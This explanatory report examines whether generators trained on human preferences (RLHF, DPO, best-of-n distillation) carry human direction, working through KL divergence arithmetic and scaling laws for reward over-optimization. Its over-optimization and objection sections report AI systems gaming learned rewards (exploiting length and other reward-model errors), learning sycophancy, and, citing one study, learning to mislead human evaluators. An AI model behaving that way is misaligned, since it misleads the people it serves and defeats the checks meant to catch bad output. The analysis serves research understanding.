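# Proposal generators trained on human choices: do they carry human direction?

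## What does it mean for a generator to carry past human choices?

Many AI systems propose several options, such as emails, images, pieces of code or plans, and let a person choose one. A model in this role is a proposal generator, and the person currently choosing from its output is the live chooser. Developers often train these generators partly on records of earlier choices, such as which of two answers a paid rater preferred, which picture a user kept, or which reply got a thumbs-up. The choices of many other people have therefore already changed what the generator tends to produce before the live chooser sees any options.

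That history complicates the question of who directs the result. If a machine searches through the possibilities and a person only approves one at the end, most of the direction seems to come from the machine. But earlier human choices shaped the machine's search, so part of that search is arguably human work done in advance. Assessing this argument requires some concepts from machine learning, which one small example can mostly explain.

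A freelance designer gets an angry email from a client who says a job came in late and wants part of the fee back. She pastes the email into an assistant, asks for a reply and gets four drafts. The first apologises and offers a discount, the second defends the delay by pointing to the client's own late changes, the third puts the matter off by proposing a call, and the fourth apologises at length without offering anything. She picks the first draft, changes a sentence and sends it, so her visible contribution is the request, the choice among four drafts and one edited sentence.

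### How preference training changes a generator

The assistant is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes a reply by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. Multiplying the probabilities each token had when it was drawn gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model defines a distribution over complete replies to any request. The designer's four drafts are four draws from that distribution.

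A model that has only learned to predict the next token makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large model of this kind completing a sentence about who was the American president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Developers therefore first train the model on example questions with good answers, which is called instruction fine-tuning. Many writers use "base model" for the model before that stage. Here the term means the model just before training on human preferences, because comparing against that model shows the effect of people's choices.

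Preference data are the records of those choices. A rater sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one. Some companies also collect choices from ordinary use, by showing a customer two answers side by side or by noting which of several generated images the customer kept. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be correct, since all the replies shown may have been wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one reply, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it. Engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time, is a looser kind of record because it is observed behaviour and nobody asked the person for a judgment.

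Asking people to judge every output during training would cost too much, so developers fit a reward model to the preference data. It takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the learned reward. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two replies' scores determines the predicted probability that people will choose one over the other. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 2 means that people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time.

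Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the generator to score highly on the learned reward. The program writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring replies become more probable. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, the developers used about 33,000 requests to train the reward model and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Unchecked, this process can drag the model far from anything sensible, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the base model:

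average learned reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. The number β sets the penalty for moving, so a large β keeps the generator near the base model.

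*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) derives the exact optimum for this trade-off. Each reply's new probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by e raised to the power of reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In an invented example, the base model apologises and makes a concrete offer in 10% of its replies to emails like the designer's, and the reward model scores such replies 2 points above all others. The share rises to about 45% with β at 1, and to 23% with β at 2. The rise to 45% is a KL divergence of about 0.41 nats, or 0.59 bits. If the designer sees four independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains an offer rises from 34% to 91%, and she may never learn that other people's preferences caused the increase.

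Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the base model. The step is larger for pairs that the current model ranks badly. The ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's serves as the reward.

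Best-of-n draws n outputs from a generator, ranks them with a reward model or another judge, and returns the top one, leaving the generator unchanged. Developers can then train the generator to imitate these winners, so that a single draw is roughly as good as the best of n. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to imitate the output of a procedure that uses more computation. The formulas for how far best-of-n shifts the output distribution can be used to quantify the selection involved.

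### Optimizing on the spot and optimizing beforehand

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two kinds of optimization that discussions of AI often conflate. Direct optimization searches for a solution when a problem is posed. For example, a chess program optimizes directly when it plays out thousands of continuations from the current position and picks the best, and it can look further with more computing time. Amortized optimization happens earlier, when a system learns from many examples of problems and good solutions to map problems straight to solutions. Given a new problem, the system just applies that mapping.

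The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a one-off cost over many uses. In the drug design paper *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a search program took 20 to 25 minutes to find good molecules built around a single chemical core. Training a generator to propose such molecules took four to five hours, but the generator then needed almost no time for each new core. Training the generator therefore saves time overall after about ten to fifteen cores.

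Preference training fits this scheme closely, as an example from the discussion that followed Millidge's post shows. Suppose a developer has a reward model and wants good replies to the designer's client. The developer can leave the generator alone, draw a hundred drafts, score them all and show the designer the best, or train the generator on the same reward so that a single draft comes out about as good. Filtering needs no further training, but all hundred drafts must be generated and scored for every email. Training does the extra work in advance. For the comparison to be strict, the training has to leave out the KL penalty. Amortized selection is selection that happens during training, so that the generator directly produces what somebody would otherwise have had to pick out.

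An amortized system no longer uses its standard when it produces an answer, which matters for the question of direction. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes fully amortized models, which predict a solution in one step without access to the objective. Likewise, the assistant need not use a reward model when it drafts the designer's reply, and no rater is involved. The raters' influence remains only in the adjusted weights. Dai and Du note that a search run at the time of the question can switch to a new scorer at once, whereas a generator trained on the old scorer needs retraining. If tastes in apology have changed since the raters made their judgments, the weights still reflect the old tastes.

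Most strong systems combine the two kinds. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a trained network to suggest promising moves and then searched among them. The designer's case has the same structure, with a person doing the search. A generator shaped by earlier selection supplies four candidates, and she does the last, small part of the optimization by choosing among them.

### Learned reward, approval and actual interests

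"What people chose", which this report has so far treated as a single thing, can refer to any of three rewards distinguished by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward is what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the rating that individual people give in practice, usually in a hurry. The proxy reward is the cheap automatic substitute used in training, most often a reward model fitted to human ratings.

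The proxy reward is the learned reward described above. The human reward corresponds to approval, meaning what people choose or rate highly at the moment of judging. The oracle reward needs a wider term, because a reply to an angry client has no answer key. That term is actual interests, or what serves the person, measured by outcomes or by her own informed judgment.

Learned reward, approval and interests can each favour a different draft of the same email. The long apology might have the highest learned reward, because raters in the preference data tended to favour warmth and the reward model scores length as if it were warmth. The designer might approve of the draft with the discount, which reads well and lets her stop thinking about the quarrel. The draft that defends the delay may serve her interests best, if the client's late changes caused the delay and he means to use any admission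 to withhold the whole fee. A rating she gives a month later, with the consequences known or at least simulated, is a hindsight judgment.

Errors can also pass between these levels. People under time pressure miss subtle mistakes and tend to accept assertive or long answers, and a reward model fitted to their ratings learns the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues reason that a generator that exploits only the reward model does limited harm, because people can recognize bad output and reject it. That safeguard fails if the exploit also works on people. Their tests of this with human evaluators bear directly on how much a live chooser can correct.

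### The argument, and where the objections strike

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. Training on preference data moves the generator away from the base model and toward outputs of the kind that people chose.
2. That movement is optimization. It shifts probability onto outputs that rank highly by some standard, as a search by the same standard would have done.
3. People supplied the standard, since it came from their choices.
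4. So the generator's search is partly human, and a person who picks one draft in four directs more than that pick suggests.

A pick among four drafts carries at most two bits of information, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of them. Proponents of the argument add to those two bits the selection that earlier people put into the drafts. Critics can accept the arithmetic and still dispute the conclusion, and most object to one particular step.

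Some doubt that training moves the generator toward what people chose (premise 1), because training directly optimizes for a high score from a reward model. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and has to extrapolate to replies that no rater saw. If training continues past the point where a higher learned reward still means a better result, which is called over-optimization, the generator may move toward outputs that people would reject.

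Premise 2 calls the movement optimization, which raises questions about its size and nature. Lambert describes a view that the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities the model already had, though he expects this to hold more for light training recipes than for the compute-heavy ones behind leading models. If preference training mostly does this, people's choices account for a modest part of a good draft. The model did learn those abilities from human writing, but it learned them by imitation, and the argument concerns selection. Others accept that the training was a search but deny that the assistant searches when the designer asks for a reply. On their view, the assistant then applies a fitted mapping, and "the generator's search" is a loose way of speaking.

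It is less obvious than it looks who supplied the standard (premise 3). Companies write the instructions for raters and decide which records to train on. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper about making models answer more briefly, says that the choice of training data decides what gets amortized. The people who curate the data therefore have a say that no rater has. Developers also use other AI models as judges, and outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest systems came from humans. Where the signal is engagement, people supplied behaviour, and there is dispute about whether behaviour amounts to a standard.

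The largest group of objections concerns the inference to human direction (step 4) and leaves all three premises unchallenged. One is that people don't always approve of what is in their interests. If they reward flattery, a generator trained faithfully on their choices will learn sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The generator would then carry their choices but not their aims. Another objection is that the past choosers were other people, none of whom knew this designer or her client. A reward model combines the preferences of many raters into one score, although those raters wanted different things and their tastes drift.

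An analogy with evolution raises a more radical doubt. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, yet it produced people who use contraception. Selecting for a trait does not necessarily produce something that pursues it, so a generator shaped by human choices may lack the aims of the people who made them. Defenders of the argument reply that developers control training far more closely than evolution controlled how humans developed.

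The last objection is that past selection may reduce the live chooser's direction instead of adding to it. If past selection has made all four drafts good at getting picked, the designer and anyone who later trains on her choice could learn very little from that choice about which reply she needed.

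## How much selection can be trained into a generator, and at what cost?

The argument's second premise is that preference training does in advance what a search would otherwise do on the spot. Best-of-n gives a natural way to measure that search, by the number of drafts somebody would otherwise have had to compare. A short calculation shows the gain from selection for each n and the resulting KL divergence from the base model.

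### The arithmetic of keeping the best

For a given request, such as the designer's, a reply's rank q is the share of the base model's possible output that the reward model scores below it. A reply of rank 0.9 scores higher than 90% of that output. A single draw from the base model is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, because ranks are shares of that same output.

The winner of best-of-n ranks below a given q only if all n replies do, which happens with probability q^n. The derivative of q^n is the density of the winner's rank:

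density of rank q = n × q^(n−1)

The base model's density is 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the factor by which best-of-n changes each reply's probability. The factor is never more than n. With n at 4, the top reply becomes four times as probable, the median reply half as probable, and a reply at rank 0.1 only 1/250 as probable.

The win rate is the chance that the winner beats one fresh draw from the base model. Averaging q over the density gives n/(n+1). The same result follows from symmetry, since the fresh draw and the n candidates all come from the base model and each of the n+1 replies is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draw is therefore the best with probability 1/(n+1).

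The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor, which is log n + (n−1) × log q. The average of log q over winners is −1/n, so:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | Win rate against the base model | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | log n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.74 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
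| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 4.58 | 4.16 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model stays below log n because the winner doesn't always come from the top 1/n of the base model's distribution. A procedure that always returned a reply from that top slice, and kept the relative probabilities within it unchanged, would make each of those replies n times as probable, so its divergence would be exactly log n. With n at 64, about 37% of best-of-n winners come from below the slice, because none of the 64 draws landed in it. As n grows, the gap between log n and the divergence of best-of-n approaches one nat.

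This also explains why the designer's choice among four drafts can carry two bits, while picking by the reward model's ranking moves the distribution of what she sends by only 0.92 bits. The rest is the information that the other three drafts rank lower, which is lost when she discards them.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

The formula assumes that rank runs continuously from 0 to 1, which requires that no single reply has noticeable probability under the base model and that no two replies tie. Real models produce a finite set of texts, so the assumption can hold only approximately. Several papers still quoted the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound.

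Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. When n is large, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time. The KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because a probability of one half can at most double. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats for the same model, and this value keeps growing with n.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the model's most likely output. If the most likely reply to a request has a probability of one in a million, the error for best-of-8 is at most about 0.0001 nats. The formula is therefore close to exact for emails and essays, provided the ranking separates the replies, but it can be far off for a yes-or-no answer or a one-word label.

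A coarse standard, like a short answer, reduces how far selection moves the model. Suppose the reward model in the designer's case scored replies only on whether they make a concrete offer, which 10% of the base model's replies do. Best-of-4 would raise that share to 34%, with a KL of 0.22 nats instead of 0.64. The formula therefore gives the furthest that selection among n drafts can move a model.

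### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Some other methods might win more often than best-of-n at the same KL. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compared best-of-n with every method that multiplies a reply's base probability by a function that never falls as the reward rises, a class that includes both best-of-n and RLHF.

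The win rate is the average of q, so maximizing it at a fixed KL has the same form as the RLHF objective, with rank in place of the learned reward. The solution multiplies each reply's probability by e^(c×q) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where the KL allowance determines c. At the KL of best-of-2, the optimal method wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. This gap is the widest for any n.

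RLHF in its usual form instead aims to weight each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the raw score. The two targets can differ greatly when scores are uneven. Suppose a reward model scores one odd reply at 20 and ordinary replies between 0 and 3. With β at 1, the RLHF target weights the odd reply e^20 times as heavily as a reply scoring 0, a factor of about 485 million. Best-of-8 makes the odd reply at most 8 times as probable as it was before selection. Whether such a score can be trusted is a separate problem with the learned reward.

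Best-of-n and RLHF are nevertheless closely related. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is the exact optimum of RLHF if the logarithm of a reply's rank replaces its reward and β, the strength of the KL penalty, equals 1/(n−1). Choosing n therefore sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is steep near rank 0 (the worst replies) and almost flat near rank 1 (the best), so best-of-n mainly steers away from bad replies and gains little from telling good ones apart. Changing the rewards has no effect as long as their order stays the same. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make the method harder to exploit than standard RLHF.

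Best-of-n is near-optimal for win rate, which counts narrow and wide wins equally, but it can do worse when the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, best-of-n's average reward is clearly below the highest achievable at the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50.

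Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more favourable result for long outputs. When n equals e raised to the KL allowance, the average reward of best-of-n approaches that of the best possible method with the same allowance. The proof assumes that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Language models meet neither condition, and Yang and colleagues present both as simplifications.

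### Training the selection into the weights

The simplest way to distil best-of-n is to train the generator on the winning replies with the ordinary next-token method. With unlimited data, this reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, but in the experiments of Gui and colleagues it barely improved on the base model. The method discards every losing reply, although the losers hold most of the information about what best-of-n changes. Under best-of-8, the log-probability of the winning reply rises by 1.2 nats on average (the KL from the table), while that of the worst reply falls by about 17.

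BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues' method, therefore trains on the best and the worst reply from each batch. The gap between their log-probabilities should widen by (n−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) on average, or about 18 nats for n = 8. This target follows from the mathematics, so developers don't have to tune it. But the target alone constrains only the ratio between the two replies' probabilities, so a generator can reach it by making both replies less probable, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long replies. They fixed this by adding the next-token training on the best replies, which keeps those replies probable, and they weighted the two parts to contribute about equally.

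The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, with about 107,000 dialogues from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and about 93,000 examples from a summarization dataset. On dialogue, the model distilled from best-of-8 sampling beat the base model in around 85% of comparisons. DPO and a related pairwise method, IPO, could reach comparable win rates only by moving much further from the base model, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of replies. An off-the-shelf reward model both supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, so the 85% shows that a generator can learn a ranking, but not whether people would agree with that ranking.

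BOND instead trains the generator to match the whole distribution of best-of-n replies, by minimizing a weighted average of two divergences. The first, which corresponds to imitating best-of-n winners, penalizes the generator for missing replies that best-of-n would return, so it tends to spread the output too widely. The second, which corresponds to reinforcement learning on the log of a reply's rank, penalizes the generator for writing replies that best-of-n would avoid, so it tends to narrow the output too far. The program estimates each reply's rank by comparing it with replies drawn from the base model for the same request.

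Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summarization, with a T5 language model as the base and a second model to score the summaries. They set n at 8 and estimated each summary's rank from 16 sampled summaries. An equal mix of the two signals brought the generator close to best-of-8 by both measures of distance. Imitation alone produced lower-ranked summaries than the mix did.

### Repeated rounds multiply

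Suppose that distillation has worked perfectly, so that a single draft from the new generator follows the best-of-n distribution. A reply that had rank q in the base model now beats a share q^n of the new generator's output. Somebody then draws k drafts from the new generator and keeps the best. The second selection multiplies each reply's probability by k × (q^n)^(k−1), on top of the n × q^(n−1) that training has already built in. The product is:

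nk × q^(nk−1)

This is the density of best-of-nk, because the best of k winners, each the best of its own n drafts, is the best of all nk drafts.

Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024, with a win rate above 99.9% and a KL of 5.9 nats, although each round needs only two candidates per request. The total KL is larger than the sum of the KLs of the individual rounds. Each round of best-of-2 moves the model 0.19 nats from its own starting point, but two rounds move it 0.64 nats from the original base model, because the second round pushes further in the same direction.

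The rule that counts multiply depends on both rounds using the same ranking. In that case, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16, with a KL of 1.84 nats. If the second round used a completely unrelated ranking, the KLs would add to 1.27 nats, and selection would be only best-of-4 on each ranking. When a person chooses live from a distilled generator, their ranking may fall anywhere between these cases, or they may even want what the training ranked low.

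Iterated BOND applies the rule by making the trained generator the new reference after a fixed number of training steps, then distilling best-of-n from it in the next round. In the summarization experiment, Sessa and colleagues compared non-iterated runs with n at 4, 8 or 16 against iterated runs with n at 2 or 4, where the reference moved every 1,000 steps. Rewards levelled off in the non-iterated runs, earlier for smaller n, but kept rising in the iterated runs. Both kinds of run had about the same reward at a given KL.

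J-BOND, the practical version of the method, needs only three drafts per request: one from the generator in training and two from a reference that trails behind it. A draft that loses to both reference drafts gets a penalty of log 16, and any other draft gets zero. The penalty is log 16 so that the average for a draft of median quality matches the size of the log of its rank, one half. Such a draft loses to both reference drafts a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of log 16, or log 2.

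On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1, so people outside Google have used generators with many rounds of selection trained into them.

The rule has no built-in stopping point, and with unlimited rounds all the probability would end up on the single reply that the reward model ranks highest. Dai and Du describe a variant that solves directly for a stable end point, where each reply's base probability is weighted by how often the reply beats the generator's own output. A penalty for diverging from the base model keeps the probability at that end point from collapsing onto one reply.

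### What goes missing in practice

In practice, distillation achieves less selection than the formula predicts. Perfect best-of-8 wins 88.9% of comparisons, while BoNBoN reached roughly 85%, which corresponds to about best-of-6. Errors in estimating ranks also matter more as n grows, because the density raises the rank to the power n−1. At n = 64, mistaking a reply of rank 0.95 for one of rank 0.97 makes its target probability almost four times too high. Small repeated rounds are attractive partly because they avoid this problem.

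A generator that imitates selection loses variety even when the imitation is perfect. With best-of-64, about 63% of the output comes from the top 1/64 of the base model's range. Imperfect training can reduce variety further, since reinforcement learning may settle on a few good solutions. Dai and Du report an experiment by Karan and Du that sharpened a base model's output by extra sampling, with no training and no reward model. On the kind of problem used to train a reinforcement learning model, the sharpened base model was about as accurate as that model when each gave a single answer. It did better when each gave several answers per problem, which Dai and Du attribute to the variety that training had removed.

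Selection is also limited to what the base model can write. Best-of-n multiplies existing probabilities, so a reply with probability zero stays at zero. Dai and Du note a related effect in methods that train on replies that pass a check. When the developer draws the same number of replies to every request, the requests the base model already handles well supply most of the training data, and requests for which every reply fails supply none.

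The changes in length that Gui and colleagues observed are a different kind of loss. Nobody asked for longer replies, and the estimated KL did not reflect how much longer they had become. Developers estimate KL from a limited sample of the enormous number of possible texts, and models that behave quite differently can have the same KL. Training against the estimate may also exploit its errors. Best-of-n on the base model avoids this because it never uses a KL estimate, and in the dialogue experiment it won often while changing length very little.

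### Training a generator for the choice that follows

Distillation trains a generator to produce a good single draft. That may be the wrong target when someone will choose among several drafts. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model allowed several attempts at a mathematics problem, which may do better by trying different strategies than by varying its best guess. The survey uses the term "inference-aware training" for methods that account for the later selection during training.

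*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) trains the generator to do better under best-of-n, which stays in use after training. Ordinary gradient-based training cannot work through the step that picks the highest-scoring draft, so the method replaces that step with a smooth approximation of the distribution of the selected reply. Given expert answers, it makes those answers more likely to be selected and makes the replies that selection already favours less likely.

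In a reinforcement learning version, one scorer picks among n drafts and a separate reward grades the pick, so training can compensate for some of the scorer's mistakes. Because only one draft has to be good, the others can vary. Chow and colleagues found that their models learned to mix their best replies with more varied ones. A generator trained this way produces a better set of drafts but a somewhat worse average draft, so scores on single drafts would understate how well it performs with selection.

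*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes changing the selection step instead of the generator. The program still draws n replies, but it picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward and λ is an adjustable temperature. When λ is close to zero, this is nearly ordinary best-of-n, and when λ is very large, it is nearly the same as sampling from the base model. In between, the output distribution approaches the one RLHF aims for as n grows, and the KL gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

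The guarantee depends heavily on λ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 16 drafts, the gap is at most 0.02 nats at λ = 1, but the bound rises to 2.3 nats at λ = 0.2, which is too loose to be useful. The paper proves theorems but runs no experiments on language models, so the practical gain is unknown.

The same paper shows that selection among whole drafts weakens as texts grow longer. It assumes a simple model in which tokens are independent and the reward is the average of a score between 0 and 1 for each token. Under this model, the best of 64 drafts gains at most roughly 0.14 over the average for a text of 100 tokens, and about 0.05 for a text of 1,000. The good and bad parts of a long draft tend to cancel out, so all 64 drafts score about the same. Keeping the gain constant would require exponentially more drafts as length increases. Selecting token by token avoids this but requires a score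 at every step, which takes a lot of computation when the scorer is a large model.

### What KL leaves out

The formula can convert any measured KL into a number of drafts. A model 5 nats from its base has moved as far as best-of-400 would have moved it. The KL of best-of-n depends only on n and is the same for any ranking of the drafts, so the 400 does not measure the amount of human selection.

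Keeping the worst of eight replies gives the same KL as keeping the best, 1.20 nats, so KL doesn't show which replies the selection favors. The worst-of-8 density, n × (1−q)^(n−1), is the mirror image of the best-of-8 density, and the replies it returns lose to the base model in eight comparisons out of nine. Ranking eight replies by an arbitrary code computed from their spelling and keeping the top one would also give a KL of 1.20 nats, without using anyone's preferences.

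A measured KL also includes everything else that training changed, such as the extra length in Gui and colleagues' experiments. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities. That is reasonable, but it concerns what training preserved and doesn't measure the contribution of whoever supplied the ranking.

KL matters to the argument about human direction because it limits how strongly past choices can have selected among the base model's replies. At 0.64 nats, no method can win more than about 81% of comparisons with the base model under any fixed ranking of replies, including the raters'. A small KL therefore shows that the choices selected only weakly. A large KL means they may have selected strongly, but it would be just as large if the selection had served nobody.

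## When does training harder on learned preferences stop helping people?

Selecting among drafts, whether when answering or in training, helps people only as far as the ranking is right. Training against a reward model tends to work well at first, because people would mostly prefer the replies that score higher. Over-optimization begins later, and both experiments and mathematics give some indication of when.

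### Why selection favours the reward model's mistakes

A reward model has to extrapolate very far from its data. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) estimate that there are more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, whereas a large preference dataset contains hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The model scores responses outside the dataset using features that were associated with preferred responses in those comparisons.

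Length is the standard example. If longer answers won because they were more informative, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and keep rewarding it far beyond the range that raters saw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions trained models that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features like length.

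Such errors run in both directions and may cancel out over ordinary replies, but they do not cancel out for the top-scoring reply. A reply gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it, so top scores are too high on average even when the reward model has no overall bias. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item. Planning software has the same problem. Ramasubramanian (2026) writes in *The Tail and the Judge* that a planner that maximizes predicted return heads for the regions where its model of the world is most overoptimistic.

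A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful reward model can become harmful without changing. A base model gives one of three replies, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score gives acceptability a weight of 60% and an irrelevant feature a weight of 40%. Only the rare reply has the feature, with a value of 1, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

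The base model's average acceptability is 0.74. RLHF with the penalty strength β at 0.1 raises it to 0.82, mainly by moving probability from the middling reply to the good one. With β at 0.01, the rare reply makes up 99.9% of the output and average acceptability drops to 0.40. A test on the base model's output would have made the reward model look reliable, since 98% of that output is two replies that the reward model ranks correctly.

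### How the true score rises and then falls

Measuring this effect with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a generator against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

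The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and with a and b as constants fitted for each proxy, two curves describe the gold score:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

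These curves were chosen because they matched the data, so their performance on new data matters. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using values of n up to 1,000, then ran n up to 60,000, about 10 nats from the initial model. The earlier fit predicted the new results.

More preference data and larger reward models both helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

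Reinforcement learning also used much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the two methods have different safe KL levels. They looked more alike when compared by proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model stands in for what raters say, so the experiment measures the gap between the learned reward and raters' approval, but not the gap between their approval and people's actual interests. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

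### What later work has confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. In DPO and related methods, the same curve used for reinforcement learning fits the relation between KL and win rate, as judged by GPT-4. In the 2024 paper on these methods, the curve had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape.

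The same rise and fall can occur when a model isn't the judge. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to any method. A generator within K nats of its base model can gain at most σ × √(2K). Separately, M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of that many normal draws lies only so far above the average. If a share p of all replies is relevant to a given request, the two limits together are:

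gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Under this model, the optimal KL is roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so doubling the preference data raises it by about 0.7 nats. Best-of-n moves the model by about log n − 1 nats, so the optimal n grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data.

This limits how much selection past raters can supply. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and one reply in a thousand is relevant to the designer's request. The cap is then log 201, or 5.3 nats. If the generator has moved 8 nats, the raters' choices cannot support the extra 2.7.

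To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could deliver. The square root of log M fitted these peaks closely, far better than M or the square root of M. If the gain were strictly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only about 40%. Log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the data do not settle the precise form. The theory also assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about other replies. Real reward models generalize, sometimes correctly, so the cap may be too strict for them.

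In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the best possible RLHF gain equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one measured from the trained model to the base model and one in the opposite direction. They present this as a refutation of the square-root rule. But if rewards follow a normal distribution under the base model, their expression reduces to σ × √(2 × KL), so the two results agree in the case that Aouad and colleagues study. In experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short.

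### Appeal, interest and error in three cases

A simple model shows which errors do the damage. Each draft has an interest, which is what it is really worth to the designer, and an appeal, which is the score that selection uses:

appeal = interest + error

Values are in standard deviations of interest across the base model's drafts, and the averages are zero. Selection always keeps the draft with the highest appeal. The table gives the expected gains over a single draft under three assumptions about the error.

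| Error | n | Gain in appeal | Gain in interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Normal, independent, same variance as interest | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| (a) The same | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
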